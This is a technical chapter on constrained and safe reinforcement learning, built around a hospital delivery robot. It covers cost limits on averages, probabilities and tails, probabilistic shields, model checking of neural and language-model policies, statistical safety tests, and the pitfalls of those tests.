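The broadest recent comparison is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. For example, agents have to reach goals without touching hazards or walk without exceeding a speed limit. Each agent trained for 500 million steps with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. The table shows how often each method's average cost was within the limit, and how often it earned the highest reward among the methods within the limit.

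| Method | How it treats the cost | Within the limit | Highest reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty from past violations | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update, as CPO does | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Adds the two extra terms to the penalty update | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
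| PPO-Cost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Tracks the remaining allowance in the state | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores the cost | 12% | 2 |

The simple Lagrangian method was the most reliable, despite the oscillation, but it earned low rewards. The two methods that most often earned the highest reward broke the limit on 17% and 29% of the tasks. Subtracting the cost from the reward worked half of the time, which is consistent with what happened to the delivery robot with a fixed penalty.

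These figures are for trained agents that were tested in a simulator and received clean measurements of their own position and surroundings. "Within the limit" means on average over many episodes. With camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a limit. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and kept to the limit less reliably.

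Spoor and colleagues studied the penalty more closely on eight tasks from an older benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, picked the best for each limit, and compared it with the simple update and the PID update. On the four navigation tasks, each with two limits, the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit in four of eight cases with the fixed multiplier, three with the simple update and four with PID. The simple update never exceeded the limit by more than 7%, but PID's average cost was 27 in one task with a limit of 10.

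Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is best, because the ranking changes with the limit even within one task. Their graphs also show why a fixed penalty can sometimes land near a limit in the benchmark tasks, though it never can for the delivery robot. The robot gains the same 150 minutes for every bump the hospital allows, so one penalty fits every limit equally well and cannot be used to reach a particular one. In the benchmark tasks, the gain from extra cost varies along the curve of reward against cost, so different penalties lead to different points on it. Where the curve is steep, small changes in the limit change the reward a lot.

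A learner can also work from a strict rule instead of a budget. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) turn a temporal-logic formula, of the kind used in model checking, into an automaton that tracks the task's progress and what the agent must currently avoid. The learner then trains a network to predict whether an action will lead to a violation later in the run, and chooses the most rewarding action that the network predicts is safe. They tested the method on a robot arm that reaches into a cluttered cabinet. The agent can still break the rule if the network's predictions are wrong.

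The delivery robot has so few states that the hospital does not need to train it. The linear program quickly gives the exact mix without the robot bumping anyone. Learning is worthwhile when the task is too large for a table, and the hospital should then train the robot in a simulator and still check its bump rate afterward.

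## Limits on the average, on the probability and on every run

The robot that follows the linear program's solution bumps 0.01 patients per trip on average, so the hospital should expect about 10 bumps over 1,000 trips. Bumps would still be common if the robot made 100 trips a day. The hospital should then expect one bump a day on average, and the chance of at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

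Write C for the number of bumps in a day of 100 trips. The hospital could limit C in four ways:

| Limit on | Formula | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| The average | E[C] ≤ d | Over many days, at most d bumps a day on average |
| The probability of any harm | P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ | A day includes a bump with probability at most δ |
| The worst tail | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst share α of days average at most d bumps |
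| Every run | C ≤ d on every possible day | No day has more than d bumps |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Its formula is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the smallest number that C stays at or below with probability at least u. With α = 0.1, it is the average over the worst tenth of days. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, contrast it with plain value at risk, which gives only the cut-off where the tail begins. Limiting the cut-off is the same as limiting a probability, and it leaves open how bad things get beyond that point.

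### Which limits imply which

If no run exceeds a limit d, the worst runs cannot average more than d, so a limit on every run implies the same limit on the tail (CVaR). A limit on the tail implies the same limit on the average over all runs. *Saute RL* (2022) describes a limit that holds with probability one as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR.

To get from an average to a probability, the hospital can use Markov's inequality. For any quantity that is never negative,

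P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a,

because each day with at least a bumps adds at least a to the total. With a = 1, the chance of a bump is at most the average number of bumps. Wachi and colleagues prove the same relation for unsafe states by adding up the chance of being in one at each step. If the hospital wants 95% of days to pass without a bump, it is therefore enough to hold the average to 0.05 a day, or 0.0005 per trip. But at an average of one bump a day, the inequality says only that the probability is at most 1. The figure of 63% needs a further assumption, that trips are independent of each other.

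The implication doesn't run the other way, and robots with the same average can also have very different tails. Each of these three averages one bump a day:

| Robot | Days with a bump | Average over the worst tenth of days |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps exactly one patient every day | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin before each trip | 63% | 3 |
| Bumps nobody on 99 days in 100, and a patient on every trip of the other day | 1% | 10 |

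The robot with the fewest bad days has the worst tail, so a limit on the probability of a bad day does little to limit the tail. It bounds the average only if the harm in one day is capped. Here the cap is 100 bumps, so E[C] ≤ 100 × 0.01 = 1.

When the limit is zero, the three kinds of limit are equivalent, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact to argue that a constrained MDP with a limit of zero can express "never" exactly.

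A guarantee "with probability one" is still slightly weaker than one that holds "in every run". The two are equivalent for avoiding harm in an MDP with finitely many states, because any sequence of steps that leads to harm is finite and has positive probability. They can differ when the guarantee is about making progress. Suppose the delivery robot is waiting for a report on the corridor, which arrives with probability one half in each cycle. The robot will get its report with probability one, but a model checker that ignores probabilities will return the endless wait as a counterexample.

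### What each limit costs in time

Suppose the robot enters the ward with the same probability on every trip, whatever happened earlier in the day. The four limits then allow very different amounts of ward use:

| Requirement for a day of 100 trips | Trips through the ward | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| At most one bump on average | 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| At most one bump on average over the worst tenth of days | 5% | 6.85 minutes |
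| No bump on at least 95% of days | 2.6% | 6.92 minutes |
| No bump on any day | 0% | 7 minutes |

A robot that remembers whether it has bumped anyone that day can do better by using the ward until the first bump and then the corridor until midnight. It would make about 43 crossings a day and never bump more than one patient, so it would meet the tail limit and even a limit of one bump in every run. But it would still bump someone on 87% of days. A guarantee that holds in every run can therefore allow harm on most days if its limit is loose.

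Limits on the average are much more common in practice, but a trained agent's worst episodes can far exceed them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average of 10 is well under a limit of 25, but its worst tenth averages 100. They also tested standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks, running each trained agent for 100 episodes with a limit of 25. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 110 and 455.

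Of the nine combinations of method and task, only CPO on the easiest task kept its average cost within the limit, at 19. Its worst tenth averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the reward that the best agents did. So the experiment shows poor control of cost in general, as well as high tail costs that an average hides.

Tightening the constraint didn't help on the navigation task with dense hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including one that directly penalised the predicted worst tenth, but the reward collapsed towards zero while the tail stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the limit and kept most of the reward. They suggest that the tail can be controlled where an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The delivery robot has such an option whenever the corridor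 is open.

### Harm that comes late

Many theorems about constrained learners limit a discounted total,

J_c = E[ Σ γᵗ c_t ],

where c_t is the cost at step t and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 500 counts for 0.66% of an immediate one. An agent that is certain to injure someone at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0066, and it passes a limit of 0.01.

Suppose the delivery robot makes one decision per second and always goes through the ward, and any bump happens three minutes into the trip. Each bump then counts for 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 0.16. The discounted cost is 0.02 × 0.16 ≈ 0.003 per trip, a third of the limit, although the robot bumps patients twice as often as the hospital allows.

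A discounted limit implies an undiscounted one. If no run lasts longer than T steps, the average total harm per run is at most d/γᵀ. For γ = 0.99, T = 500 and d = 0.01, the bound is about 1.5 bumps per trip, which is too loose to be useful to the hospital.

Discounting has mathematical advantages. Wachi and colleagues note that if reward and cost have the same discount factor, a learner can combine them into a single total, which Lagrangian methods rely on. Chow and colleagues consider discounting natural in finance and marketing, where current costs matter more. They omit discounting from limits on the probability of failure, because a future threat is often as important as a present one.

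The mismatch can also arise between training and testing. Tetteh and Fleming tested methods that train on discounted totals, but the evaluation uses undiscounted ones. An engineer who quotes a theorem beside a test result should check that both refer to the same kind of total.

### Guarantees during training and after it

Wachi and colleagues record, for each method in their survey, whether its safety guarantee covers training, the finished decision policy, or neither. Of the many methods they list that limit the average cost and learn by interacting with the environment, only one has a guarantee that covers training. Several of the most popular, including CPO and the simple Lagrangian methods, have no guarantee in their table.

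In this literature, a "violation" in an episode usually means the expected cost minus the limit, so a learner with "zero violation" may still hurt people, as a delivery robot that stayed exactly at the limit would.

Researchers also add up violations in different ways. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes a sum in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones from a sum that counts only the excesses. Over 100 rounds of 1,000 trips each, the learner that alternated between the ward and the corridor has an offsetting sum of zero. Its excess-only sum is 500 bumps, because it went 10 bumps over the limit in each of 50 rounds.

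Earlier methods allowed a total violation that grew roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger guarantees when some decision policy is strictly under the limit. If the learner knows such a policy from the start, it can keep the violation at zero throughout learning, with a probability as close to one as desired. If such a policy exists but nobody knows it, the learner can still keep the total violation within a fixed bound. The first guarantee applies to the hospital, because "always take the corridor" is known to be strictly under the limit.

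A guarantee that covers training can also require a lot of data. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that the excess over the limit stays small throughout training with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where K is the number of updates and δ is the chance of a bad estimate in any one update. For 1,000 updates and an overall probability of 90%, δ has to be 0.0001. If the hospital also wanted the sampling error in the bump rate below 0.005, the theorem would require about 850,000 trips for each update. Only a simulator could supply that many trips, so the guarantee would apply to the simulator.

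### A shield that carries a budget

The classical shield described earlier allows no risk, while a limit on the average leaves individual decisions unchecked. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) check every decision against a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

1. **Compute the smallest possible risk.** For each state s, let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any decision policy can achieve from there. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

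   β(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) β(s′).

The usual way to solve this equation starts at zero and works upwards, so stopping early would underestimate the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that approaches the answer from above.

2. **Put a safety budget in the state.** The agent's state becomes a pair (s, q), where q is the risk it may still take. It starts with q = p.

3. **Restrict the mixtures of actions.** In each state, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action and a new budget q′(s′) for each state that might follow. No new budget may be smaller than β(s′), and the new budgets may not exceed the current one on average:

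   Σ x(a) T(s, a, s′) q′(s′) ≤ q, summed over all a and s′.

For one trip of the delivery robot, the only unsafe state is a bump, and p is 0.01. Before a bump, the smallest possible risk is 0.1 in the occupied ward, where the robot can only drive on, and 0 everywhere else. If the robot were certain to enter the ward, the new budgets would average at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which exceeds p. If it entered with probability 0.5, the minimum average would be 0.01, which the shield permits. So the shield allows any mixture with at most a 50% chance of entering the ward, and a learner inside it will settle on the mixture that the linear program found.

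The budget rises from 0.01 to 0.1 when the robot finds the ward occupied and falls to 0 when it finds the ward empty, so the shield can allow the crossing. A fixed limit in every state would forbid it.

By the main theorem, every decision policy the shield permits reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. This again follows from Markov's inequality. An agent in an unsafe state must have a budget of at least β = 1. The budget never rises on average, so its expected value stays at or below p, and the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most p. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the guarantee covers an untrained robot on its first trip as well as a trained one. If the values of β are exact, the best policy the shield permits is also the best of all policies that keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state at or below p.

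This requires the engineer to know the safety dynamics, which are the transition probabilities that affect whether the agent reaches an unsafe state. The rewards and anything else that doesn't affect safety can be unknown. In a Pac-Man-like game with more than 100,000 states, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculated the risks from the ghost's movements and left out the coins. For the delivery robot, the 20% and the 10% have to be right, but the travel times can be wrong.

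In experiments on grid mazes, a data-streaming task and Pac-Man, the shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned much more slowly than an unconstrained learner when the shortest route was too dangerous. CPO and a Lagrangian method also appeared to learn the constraint, but they did not earn a good reward in any task.

### When the risk estimate is itself learned

*ProSh* keeps the budget but does not require known probabilities. The agent learns a cost critic, a function that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. When the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield blends in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the mixture fits the budget.

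The resulting promise is weaker. It limits the expected discounted cost, and only up to an error term:

J_c ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the extra term is 0.2, which is 20 times the hospital's limit. To keep the extra term below 0.001, the critic could never be wrong by more than 0.000005. Nobody can observe the largest error in a large problem, so the formula explains what the safety depends on better than it certifies any particular robot.

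In six simulated tasks, ProSh nevertheless exceeded its limits only occasionally and by small amounts, while several standard methods often exceeded theirs. A method that tracks the remaining allowance was also safe, but earned almost no reward on the two hardest navigation tasks.

The third shield again limits a probability. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train two decision policies, one for the task and a backup that minimises the probability of a violation. Before each action, the shield checks how likely a violation would be if the agent took that action and the backup then took over permanently. If this probability is below the budget for that step, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup chooses. If the step budgets add up to at most ε and the backup is safe enough from the start, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with late violations counting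 as much as early ones.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how the shield determines the risk. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first step. If they are estimated from data, it holds at a confidence level, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. If the agent learns the risk directly, without a model, the theorem covers only the result that learning converges to.

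The two shields that limit a probability divide the allowed risk differently. Suppose the hospital allows a 5% chance of any bump in a day of 100 trips, each trip counts as one step, and each crossing of the ward carries a 2% risk. The budget-carrying shield lets the robot cross on its first two trips and, with probability 54%, on the third. If Goodall and Belardinelli's shield splits the 5% equally, it allows 0.05% per trip, so the robot never crosses. They suggest better schemes, such as carrying over unused risk, which would allow two crossings.

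In theory, the budget-carrying shield gives up less reward. But when Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two shields with known probabilities, their own earned more reward in all four environments. They attribute this to the budget-carrying shield's larger set of choices, because its learner must pick a budget for every possible next state. Each shield fell slightly short of the required safety probability in one environment, by an amount within the variation between training runs.

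### Is an average the right form for a moral requirement?

A limit on the average number of bumps per trip lets harmless trips make up for harmful ones. Many people would say that a moral rule doesn't allow this, because it forbids certain acts no matter how many trips are harmless. A hospital that sets the limit above zero accepts some bumps in advance, and the optimiser will use up the whole allowance if doing so saves time.

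A limit on the average also does not distinguish between a small risk to many people and certain harm to one. In the ward, the robot gains 150 minutes for each bump. Suppose a patient is asleep in a doorway on a rare trip, and the only way round takes three hours longer. The best decision policy under the limit is to push through, because the robot gains 180 minutes for that bump instead of 150. It would do this knowing that the patient was there. *SB-TRPO* adds that a positive limit encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk, and that researchers often choose it to help learning progress, a reason unrelated to ethics. Goodall and Belardinelli consider such limits often inappropriate where safety is critical.

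The argument for limiting the average starts from the problems with a limit of zero. Under a zero limit, the robot cannot deliver medicines when the corridor is closed, so patients go without them. No real corridor is perfectly safe, so a hospital that insisted on zero risk could never switch the robot on. A zero limit works only in a model that includes a completely safe option, and engineers often create one by leaving out small risks.

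An average also counts every injured patient equally. A limit on the probability of any harm does not, because after one bump, a second on the same day doesn't count against the limit. If the limit were 5% of days with a bump, the robot could meet it by crossing the ward on every trip on 5.8% of days and never on the others. It would then make more than twice as many crossings, and bump more than twice as many patients, as a robot that spread its crossings evenly under the same limit.

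The hospital can use different forms of limit for different risks. It can forbid the robot in every run from driving into a person it has detected, which settles the case of the sleeping patient, and limit the average of the remaining risk. It can also replace "no risk" with "no avoidable risk" by setting the shield's budget p at the start of each trip to the smallest possible risk. With the corridor open, that budget is 0 and the robot must take the corridor. With the corridor closed, it is 0.02 and the robot may use the ward. This is the hospital's strict requirement, and it always leaves at least one permitted action.

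But the rule gives no weight to time. If the corridor carried a one-in-a-million risk of a bump and an hour-long route through the basement carried none, the robot would have to take the basement route even for urgent deliveries. To prevent this, someone has to decide how small a risk can be ignored, and that threshold can be criticized as arbitrary, just like the limit of 0.01.

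## Measuring a finished policy: exact checking and trials

Once the hospital has a finished decision policy, it can find out how often that policy breaks the rule. If it trusts the robot's MDP, it can calculate the rate from it. Otherwise, it has to run trials and count the bumps.

### From a decision policy to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a decision policy fixes every choice, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next ones with set probabilities. Write p(s) for the probability that a run from state s ever reaches a harmful state. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 where harm is out of reach. Everywhere else,

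p(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) p(s′), summed over the next states s′.

This gives one linear equation per state, and probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve them all together. If the decision policy is random, the sum also averages over its actions. This is the delivery robot's chain in PRISM's language, for the decision policy that crosses the ward on half of its trips:

```
dtmc
module robot
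  // 0 start, 1 occupied ward, 2 empty ward, 3 bumped, 4 delivered
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=4) + 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.4:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.9:(s'=4);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=4);
  [] s>2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The engineer writes the requirement in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, as P≤0.01(◇ bumped). The checker computes p = 0.1 in the occupied ward and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at the start, which is exactly the limit, so the requirement holds.

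### Checking a neural network

A tool can find what a neural network policy does in each state by running the network on that state, even though the policy isn't stored as a table. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) starts at the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. It then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The method works for any network architecture because it uses only the network's outputs.

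Leaving out the untaken actions saves a lot of memory. In a taxi task with 8,576 states, the trained network visits only 252. The savings are smaller in a task where the agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid:

| Grid | Transitions in the full MDP | Transitions in the chain | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 119 million | 29 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
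| 11 × 11 | 212 million | 52 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 360 million | 89 million | 110 minutes | Failed |

On the 8 GB laptop that Gross and colleagues used, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP of even the smallest grid. The limit for the chain was between 1.8 and 3 million states. A larger computer would raise that limit, but state explosion affects this method too.

The tool also requires a network without memory. For networks with memory, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate the chance of bad behaviour from samples, with a bound on the error, in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Policies that choose actions at random are less of an obstacle, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers them.

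Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use a language model as the decision-maker, turning each state into a prompt and reading an action from the reply. Their largest chain had 691 states, and one model failed to finish a task within five hours. On a slippery frozen lake, four of the five small models they tested fell through the ice with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a trained network. The fifth never fell in and would have ranked first on safety alone, but it visited only four squares, and reaching the goal takes at least seven.

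Exact checking also finds failures in policies that score well. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write the weights of small networks directly, without training. One network had to complete two taxi jobs without ever carrying a passenger while its fuel was below 4 units. It chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. Other networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still finished two jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were all in states they never reached.

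The result covers only the property that the engineer checked. All six networks that Gross obtained for the two-job task completed both jobs with probability 1. When he added a third job, four still succeeded with probability 1, but two succeeded with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this because it stopped at the second delivery.

An exact result also does not show that a network's choices have a sound basis. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a network that chooses doses for intensive-care patients in a 717-state model built from about 17,000 patient records. Under the network's policy, patients in the model survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve (the lowest is 0.633). But in 93.4% of states, the input that influenced the network most was the amount of fluid the patient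 had received in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This is optimal in the model, whose probabilities come from treatment between 2001 and 2012, but may not work elsewhere.

### What a learner ought to do

Rule-based agents have obligations written in logic, while learners usually have numerical rewards and costs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, connect the two with a deontic logic, which is a logic of what an agent ought to do. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind and should keep away from a playground:

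⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇ playground)]

This means that the agent α ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.75, it never reaches the playground. In this logic, an agent has an obligation if every strategy with the highest expected reward ensures the condition. To check an obligation, the algorithm computes the best decision policy, deletes all other actions and uses Storm to test the condition on the remaining model. On a model with 50,000 states, the checks with reported times took 21 to 25 seconds each.

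"Ought" therefore has an unusual meaning here, because the obligations come from the reward. Under this logic, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed ought to cross the ward, and it has no obligation to keep the chance of a bump below 0.01. A failed check shows that the reward does not produce the duty the hospital intended. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) distinguishes having an obligation, which depends on the best policy, from meeting it, which depends on what the agent does.

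When the reward produces the wrong duty, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjust the decision policy rather than the reward. The drone's reward-maximising route almost always passes over the playground. Their most successful method raises the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it is below 0.75 and raises the expected reward otherwise. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, and the probability ended up oscillating around 0.75. The designers would have to check the exact version they deploy, because the probability might be below 0.75 in the version before or after it.

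They should also check the policy in the form in which it will run. In another experiment, a learner explored 24 random grids behind a shield. When it followed only the reward, it never learned to avoid the forbidden actions itself, and its average chance of meeting the obligation fell below 0.2 without the shield.

Makarova and Abbas build the obligation into the learning algorithm, which switches to a higher-reward action only if the condition remains likely enough to hold. As published, this test has a gap because it assumes that the agent will follow its old choices after taking the new action. Suppose the agent goes from A to the goal, and from B back to A. Switching A's action to "go to B" passes the test, since the old choices lead from B to the goal. But under the new policy, the agent moves between A and B forever. Running the model checker on the final policy would reveal the loop,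 and Makarova and Abbas do verify the final policy in their experiments, which use models of four and six states.

The logic can also express what an agent ought to do after it has failed, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. If wind pushes the drone north towards the playground, it ought to return to its starting point. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check this by placing the drone in the failed state and testing the second obligation from there. The hospital needs a similar rule, because a limit of 0.01 bumps per trip does not cover what the robot does after a bump. It could add a state for "has bumped a patient" and require that, from that state, the robot stops and calls a nurse with probability at least 0.99.

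### Counting bumps

If the hospital has no model it trusts, it can run the robot and count. Suppose the true chance of a bump is p on every trip and the trips are independent. Then n trips in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trips without a bump, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a bump is at most about 1% per trip. It needs 3,000 such trips to lower that limit to 0.1%.

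If there were k bumps, the upper bound is the p at which k or fewer bumps would have had a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trips out of n. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a two-sided 95% interval, replace 0.05 with 0.025 and find the lower end in the same way, as the p at which k or more bumps would have had a 2.5% chance. The method is exact in the sense that its confidence level is never below the stated one, even for small samples. *SAFER* (2025) uses it to bound the risk that a language model's set of sampled answers contains no acceptable one.

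| Trips | Bumps | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.57% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.56% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.69% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |

The fourth row shows the result the hospital should expect from the robot that crosses the ward on half of its trips. Its measured rate is exactly at the limit, but the bound is well above it. No number of trials solves this, because the optimiser always uses the whole allowance, and a robot that does so passes a valid test at 95% confidence at most 5% of the time.

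To get a robot that is likely to pass, the hospital has to optimise under a tighter limit than the one it wants to prove. If the robot is limited to 0.005 bumps per trip, it has about a four in five chance of passing a test that allows at most 12 bumps in 2,000 trips. But the test would injure about ten patients unless the hospital uses something else in their place.

### What rare harms cost to test

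Rarer harms require longer tests. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

The lower figure is easy to check. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule requires about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

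Showing that the cars are only somewhat better than people is much harder. If they really cause 20% fewer deaths, the Clopper-Pearson bound has to fall between 0.8 and 1 death per 100 million miles. To have an even chance of that, the cars would have to drive almost 7 billion miles, killing about 54 people. Injuries are more common than deaths, so measuring them takes fewer miles.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, offers one reply: it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers had already earned, since nobody would build a car without many precautions. But the post adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

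The hospital can avoid some risky trials by measuring two probabilities separately. It can estimate the chance that patients are up and about in the ward by observation, which injures nobody. Only the 10% chance of a bump in an occupied ward needs risky trials. A model checker can then combine the two estimates, although each is an interval rather than an exact probability.

### A learner that can return nothing

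A test can also be part of the learning algorithm. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed this in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and developed it in a 2019 paper. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A user defines a measure g of unwanted behaviour, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must satisfy

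Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random data it receives and alg(D) is what it returns. The usual design has three steps:

1. Split the data into a part for choosing and a part for testing.
2. Use the first part to find a promising candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate, at confidence 1 − δ. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

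The algorithm can return an unacceptable candidate only if the upper bound is below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof doesn't depend on how the candidate was trained, so step 2 can use any method, including an uninterpretable neural network.

"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the guarantee. The hospital therefore also needs a fallback, such as "always take the corridor" for the delivery robot. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes another limit: a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. A hospital that buys a finished robot could still run the safety test on it, but could only accept or reject the robot.

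### Safety tests for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to language models. People compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model and a cost model, which each score answers. They then train the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold τ, using a Lagrange multiplier.

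Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate is likely to pass the test afterwards. The safety test uses fresh data. For m test answers with average cost c̄ and standard deviation σ, the upper bound is

c̄ + t σ / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ and m. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is at most 0. (The printed test compares the cost itself with 0, so it matches the stated guarantee only when τ is 0.)

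To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. No run returned an unsafe model, so the zero-failure formula gives a failure rate of at most 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But each run used 1,000 examples resampled from the same data, so the runs were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test can reject an unsafe one.

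In a second experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 for the safety test, and tried five thresholds once each. Their method met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, failed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

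The weakest part of the guarantee is the cost model. Its training depends only on the difference in cost between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well and could turn a pass into a fail. Chittepu and colleagues removed the Safe RLHF training terms that pushed harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The remaining comparisons don't determine what a cost of 0 means, so a proof that the average cost is below 0 is weak evidence of low harm until someone compares the scores with human judgements.

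The limit also applies only to the average, whereas *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a limit on the probability of harm. The theorem assumes that users' later prompts resemble the test prompts.

### How a valid test gives a wrong answer

Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of the delivery robot, each just over the limit of 0.01, and tests each on 300 trips. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one passes is almost two in three. If the supplier presents only that one, its certificate looks perfect. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the versions, so that each has to pass at 0.25%. Each version then needs 597 clean trips instead of 299, which is only about twice as many even though the threshold is 20 times stricter. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses bounds that hold for all candidate language-model policies at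 once, so an engineer can pick the one with the best average among those that meet a minimum safety requirement, without a further correction. If none meets it, the method abstains or uses a baseline chosen in advance.

Reusing test data has a similar effect but is harder to spot. If engineers study a robot's failures, fix them and test on the same recorded situations, the second result is not evidence about new situations. Reuse is more tempting with language models because test prompts are easy to store and run again. A retest needs new data and counts as another attempt when the 5% is divided.

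The formulas also assume that trips are independent. The earlier robot bumps patients on only one day in 100, but on every trip that day. If the hospital runs 300 trips over three days, it has a 97% chance of seeing no bumps. Spreading the trips over 300 days would reduce this to about 5%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many days, wards and software versions a test covered, as well as how many trips.

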